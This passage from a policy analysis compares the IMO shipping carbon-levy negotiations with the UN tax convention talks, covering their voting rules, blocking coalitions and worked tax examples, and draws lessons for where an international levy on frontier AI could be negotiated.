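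China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were among those that opposed a flat levy. In April 2025 most governments backed a compromise, the Net-Zero Framework, which would charge a ship only for emissions above set limits. There are two limits, one stricter than the other, on the greenhouse gas that a ship's fuel causes per unit of energy, and both tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that exceeded them would have to buy "remedial units" at a price that depended on how far over it was (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026).

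For 2028, the looser limit was 4% below the 2008 average and the stricter one 17% below. Emissions above the looser limit would cost $380 a tonne, and those between the two limits $100. A ship that still burned fuel at the 2008 average and emitted 10,000 tonnes would owe $152,000 for the 400 tonnes above the looser limit and $130,000 for the 1,300 tonnes between the limits. The total, $282,000, is less than a fifth of what the islands' levy would have cost it.

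Ships would pay a new net-zero fund directly, much as oil importers pay the oil pollution funds, so no national treasury could withhold the money. The fund would help developing countries cut their shipping emissions and reward ships that use the cleanest fuels.

### How the majority disappeared

In April 2025, 63 states voted for the framework, 16 voted against and 24 abstained. Several Pacific states abstained because they thought the charge was too weak. The American delegation had already left the talks.

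That vote only approved the text. To make it binding, governments had to adopt it as an amendment to the treaty on pollution from ships, which takes a two-thirds majority of the treaty parties present and voting. Abstentions don't count, so a repeat of the April result, with 80% in favour, would have been enough.

Amendments to this treaty don't have to wait for every parliament to ratify them. Under a procedure called tacit acceptance, an adopted amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties that together register at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. This lets a majority move quickly, but it also gives a few states with large ship registries far more weight than their votes do. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the tonnage.

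Before the adoption meeting in October 2025, the United States threatened countries that backed the shipping framework with measures such as visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. At the meeting, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, so the meeting ended without a vote on adoption. Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, abstained, while the rest of the EU opposed the delay.

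If the 106 states that took a side had voted the same way on adoption, 36 votes would have been enough to block it. The opponents had 57, a majority even without the two-thirds rule. The supporters had lost their majority in six months, probably in large part because of American threats, though some governments also had their own doubts about the cost and the supply of clean fuel.

### The talks that ended on 4 December 2026

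In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework altogether, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Oil producers including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates argued that any framework should rest on consensus, which would have given each of them a veto. Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026) reported that the framework remained the agreed basis for further talks after the spring session.

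By September the supporters seemed to have recovered. Observers thought that at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system to set prices and collect the money, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*. Japan proposed letting shipowners direct their own contributions instead, and observers said other delegations "robustly rejected" the idea.

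The talks ended without a decision for the second time on 4 December 2026. Most countries backed the two limits and the fund, but a handful prevented an agreement, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The United States rejects any global carbon levy and proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as a clean alternative, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*.

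Two-thirds support for a system of central pricing does not guarantee two-thirds support for a particular text. Governments had filed four proposals to amend the treaty before the session, but the meeting voted on none of them because delegates hadn't agreed on a design. Some supporters of the framework may also have preferred another delay to a recorded vote that Washington could punish them for.

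They approved an outline for more talks that makes substantial concessions. The framework's two limits would start as one and split later, but the outline sets no date for the split and no figures for the limits. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Lloyd's Register* (2026), a Greek report, the ship certifier Lloyd's Register says that governments also haven't agreed on a levy and are considering a ceiling on the price that ships would pay.

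The outline also adds an "invest compliance option", which builds on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. It would let a company invest in projects that make shipping cleaner instead of paying into the fund. Suppose a shipping company owed $1 million. Under the framework, the money would go to the fund, which would decide how to spend it. Under the new option, the company could buy a $1 million stake in a fuel plant, keep it and earn 6% a year. If it had planned to buy the stake anyway, missing the limit would cost it nothing. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the investment would go to projects that banks would finance and that small island states would be "the last to benefit".

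Other delegations had rejected Japan's version of this in September, but three months later a similar idea was in the text. Companies would find it just as attractive in an AI levy. A developer that owed $100 million to an access fund could offer to build a data centre in Kenya instead. Kenyans would get computing power nearby, but the developer would own the building and charge them to use it.

Under the outline, the rules could take effect in 2029, and the first data collection period would start on 1 January 2030. When governments adjourned in 2025, the earliest the rules could take effect was March 2028, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). A working group will meet from 31 March to 6 April 2027, followed by a one-day session of the full committee on 8 April and another important meeting in October. Tonga fears the same disagreements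 will return at the next meeting. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said the islands were willing to take the fight elsewhere, for example to the International Court of Justice.

### The African Group's tax convention

Island states had little choice but to raise shipping emissions at the IMO, because it writes the rules for shipping. African governments moved the subject of tax from the OECD to the UN. In 2022 the African Group, a bloc of 54 states led by Nigeria on this issue, put forward the resolution that opened the UN talks. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes their complaint that the OECD's reforms still sidelined developing countries.

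The group had enough votes to pass the terms of reference for the tax convention, which a UN committee approved in August 2024 by 110 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. When the General Assembly voted in November, Argentina joined them and most EU members abstained.

The United States left the UN tax convention talks in February 2025, on the first day of the negotiating committee's work. Shrier (2025) called the convention's goals "unwelcome overreach" in *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* and said his country would take no further part. The other governments stayed and argued about the voting rules.

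In the UN tax convention talks, the African Group wanted decisions made by simple majority, while European governments wanted consensus, under which any formal objection would block a decision. Britain, France, Italy, Malta and the Czech Republic proposed a consensus rule, but an "overwhelming majority" voted it down, according to a campaigner quoted in Damiani's *United Nations makes progress on development of universal cooperation convention*. The committee must try for consensus first. If that fails, a simple majority can approve the convention, but the protocols, which are separate treaties attached to it, need two-thirds, according to PwC's *UN kicks off negotiations on international tax cooperation; US withdraws* (2025).

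The difference between a two-thirds and a simple majority could matter. If all 44 states that abstained in August 2024 had voted no, the terms of reference would have had 110 votes out of 162, two more than the 108 needed for two-thirds. A developing-country majority that held together could therefore narrowly pass a protocol against every reluctant government, but the protocol would fail if three of its supporters voted no instead. The lead official in the services talks told delegates in August 2026 that a simple majority would be enough, according to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026). That doesn't match the rule the committee adopted, and a close vote would surely revive the dispute.

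European delegates can also refuse to cooperate. In the same session, a Belgian delegate said that if the majority simply decided, dissenting countries had no reason to contribute. A few European delegates sat out part of an afternoon. A committee vote can't make their parliaments ratify anything. Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*, an Italian article, reports experts' fears of a "tax jungle" in which developing countries ask for one set of rules, rich countries apply another and companies refuse to pay twice.

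### Taxing a service sold from abroad

The UN published drafts of the convention and its two protocols in July 2026. One protocol covers tax disputes. The other covers services sold across borders and matters more for AI, because it would let a country tax a foreign company's sales to its people even if the company had no office there.

The country where the customers are could tax the gross payment, before the company deducts any costs, up to a maximum rate. For an automated digital service, it could base its claim on where the consumers live, where the users are, or where the user data comes from. The company's home country could tax the income too, but it would have to credit the foreign tax against its own. The maximum rates are still blank.

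Suppose the rate is 5%. A developer sells $100 million of AI subscriptions in a country and makes $10 million profit on them. Its home country taxes profit at 21%.

| | Market state collects | Home state collects | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax where the customers are | 0 | $2.1m | $2.1m |
| 5% tax, home state has joined and gives a credit | $5m | 0 | $5m |
| 5% tax, home state has not joined and allows only a deduction | $5m | $1.05m | $6.05m |

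In the middle row the home state gives up all its tax, but the credit covers only $2.1 million of the $5 million. The National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association, objects that this would happen routinely, since many services have low margins. Its *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol* (2026) adds that the United States gives no credit for taxes that aren't income taxes. The draft would cover digital services taxes, which aren't income taxes.

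The association also cites an Oxford Economics study, which found that a similar tax would cost developing countries as much in lost trade and investment as it raised. The International Chamber of Commerce paid for the study, so it deserves some caution, but several governments have also asked for an economic assessment before the committee sets any rates. A gross tax can raise prices for local customers.

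Instead of the gross tax, a developer could choose to pay ordinary profit tax on a "reasonable allocation" of its profit to the country. If that allocation were the whole $10 million and the local tax rate were 30%, it would owe $3 million instead of $5 million. *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, from ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, contrasts this vague wording with the UN's model treaty, whose formula would assign only 30% of that profit to the country, giving a bill of $900,000. ICTD warns that a group could also leave very little profit in the subsidiary that sells the service.

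A developer that is losing money, as several of the leading ones are, would presumably choose the profit option and owe nothing.

### What states said about covering AI

The July draft defines automated digital services as services provided over the internet or another network with "minimal human involvement". Its list of examples includes cloud computing and search engines, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), but the list isn't exhaustive. A chatbot subscription seems to fit the definition already.

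In August the African Group asked to change the definition to say "no or minimal involvement", so that it would clearly cover AI systems that work without people, and to add AI services to the list. Russia supported adding AI. Kenya argued that no list could be complete and asked for a catch-all clause. The United Arab Emirates urged caution because the definition was already very broad and had no minimum level of revenue or transactions.

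The definition of an automated digital service matters much less than the definition of AI in a special levy. Under the draft, payments for services other than automated digital services, insurance and transport count as ordinary fees for services, which the customer's country can also tax. A developer that proved its product wasn't an automated digital service would mostly fall under a different article, with somewhat different rules about which country may tax. The definition would matter more if governments set a higher rate for digital services than for others.

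The maximum rates could also restrict an AI levy. The draft covers digital services taxes and taxes with similar effects, and it exempts only VAT and other general consumption taxes. A 3% charge on AI revenue would probably count towards the maximum. If the maximum were 5%, a member that already took 5% of payments for digital services could not add the levy. However, the limit would protect only companies resident in countries that had joined. If France joined and the United States didn't, a member could charge OpenAI more than Mistral, unless another treaty prevented it. American companies would then have some reason to want their government back in the talks, but they could also readily complain of discrimination.

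### Old treaties and the Nairobi session

The most contested issue in August was what would happen to existing tax treaties. ICTD calculates that they cover about 81% of the world's trade in services, but only 11% of low-income countries' services imports. A protocol that applied only where no treaty existed would therefore reach little of the world's services trade, though it could still matter a great deal to individual countries. In the average lower-middle-income country, treaties cover only 35% of services imports.

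European governments want each state to list the treaties that the protocol would override. The African Group rejects this, and Ghana said little would be left of the protocol if its main rules were optional. India objected to any rule that made a country's right to tax depend on another country's consent. The July draft allows no reservations, so a country couldn't join and exempt itself from particular articles, but it leaves the rule on existing treaties blank.

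Even the strongest version of that rule would leave a country bound by its treaty with the United States, because changing the treaty requires American consent. A country without such a treaty, like Kenya, can already tax payments to American companies under its own law. With the United States outside, the protocol would give its members almost no new legal right over income that an American company earns directly. They would gain more when the seller is a subsidiary in a member country, such as an Irish company that sells its American parent's software in Africa. Ireland's signature could matter more to them than most others, but Ireland is among the governments asking for a gentler convention.

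Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations* is more hopeful. Tove Maria Ryding, who follows the talks for this European network of campaign groups, argues that American companies will have to obey the rules of any country where they want to do business. She also finds it refreshing that the United States isn't dominating the talks. She is right that governments have considerable power over firms that sell in their territory, but they had it before the talks began, and it has not prevented American retaliation against digital services taxes.

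The committee released a revised draft of the main convention on 16 November 2026, and governments are discussing it in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December. On the second day Kenya, speaking for the African Group, proposed a new article on the right to tax and on cooperation when several countries claim the same income. Pakistan complained that the revised text grants no right to tax and asked for a further protocol on the digital economy, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of running updates. Earlier wording would have obliged countries to renegotiate treaties that conflicted with the article, and the African Group objected in August when the drafters removed that wording.

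The committee has three more sessions in 2027 and is due to send its texts to the General Assembly that September. Governments would then have to ratify them, and the July draft of the services protocol doesn't set the number of ratifications required.

### Who can block, and what a majority gets

The developing countries' position looks stronger in the tax talks than in the shipping talks. No minority can stop the Assembly from approving the convention, while at the IMO a third of the voters can block an amendment. The United States, the most determined opponent, has also left the tax talks, whereas in London its diplomats were in a position to press wavering delegations in the hours before a vote.

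But a winning majority at the IMO would gain more than one in the UN tax talks. Under the pollution treaty, port authorities must not treat ships from non-member countries more favourably than members' ships. Inspectors in Rotterdam could hold an American ship to the new rules even if the United States had rejected them. Countries in the tax convention would have no comparable power over a company in California.

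| Forum | Votes needed | Who can block | Effect on a company whose home state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD tax talks | Consensus | Any government willing to hold out | None, unless the home state agrees to one |
| IMO amendment | Two-thirds of treaty parties voting | A third of voters; later, states with half the tonnage | Members can enforce the rules on its ships in port |
| UN tax convention | Simple majority | No minority, though any state can refuse to ratify | Its home state's existing tax treaties still protect it |
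| UN services protocol | Two-thirds | A third of voters | The same, except for subsidiaries in member countries |
| Treaty among willing states | Each member's consent | Nobody outside the group | Members can charge their own customers' spending |

The United States had less at stake in the shipping charge than it would have in an AI levy, because many of the payers of an AI levy would be its own leading companies. Few ocean-going ships fly the American flag, and most of the companies that would pay the shipping charge are in Europe and Asia. The United States objected largely to protect fuel producers and keep down the price of traded goods. If it could still turn a 63 to 16 majority for the charge into a defeat, supporters of an AI levy should expect at least as much pressure.

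### A forum for an AI levy

The OECD looks closed for now. Its talks need consensus, and the American delegate has said that AI doesn't belong in them.

The UN tax convention could take up an AI levy later. Under the July draft, its members would meet regularly and could adopt further protocols, so Pakistan's idea for a protocol on the digital economy could be expanded to cover AI. Developing countries would have the votes to start it. The convention would suit a levy that each country charged on its own customers' spending and kept, since the services protocol already does something close to that. It would suit a pooled fund for inspectors much less, because the delegates are mostly tax officials and the drafts cover which country may tax, not how to spend the money jointly. Work on a new protocol is unlikely to begin before the Assembly votes in September 2027, and ratification would take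 longer.

A specialised agency like the IMO would have more useful powers. Its members can tighten the rules by amendment, and under tacit acceptance the new rules take effect without a fresh round of ratification. But governments joined the IMO's treaties over decades, mainly to prevent accidents and oil spills, before anyone proposed a carbon charge. No AI agency has a treaty like that. The political leaders who called in September for states to explore an international institution for frontier AI could propose one, with a small inspection fee and tacit acceptance of amendments. The United States and China would probably insist on consensus before they joined such a body, and they might be right to expect the fee to grow.

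The remaining choice is a treaty among governments that already want a levy, so no opponent could move to adjourn the talks. The EU similarly extended its carbon market in 2024 to ships calling at its ports, while the IMO was still negotiating. It didn't need to win an IMO vote, and shipowners pay because they need European ports. Governments in an AI treaty could likewise charge what customers in their own countries spend on frontier AI, and let other countries join later.

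Such a group would have less claim to speak for the world than a UN body, and it would be small enough for the United States to pressure its members one at a time, as it did with Canada over digital taxes. Members could reduce that risk by agreeing in the treaty to respond jointly to tariffs on any of them, and by requiring a large majority to suspend the levy or postpone a decision on it. The shipping framework's supporters had no such protection, and a motion that needed only a simple majority stopped them.
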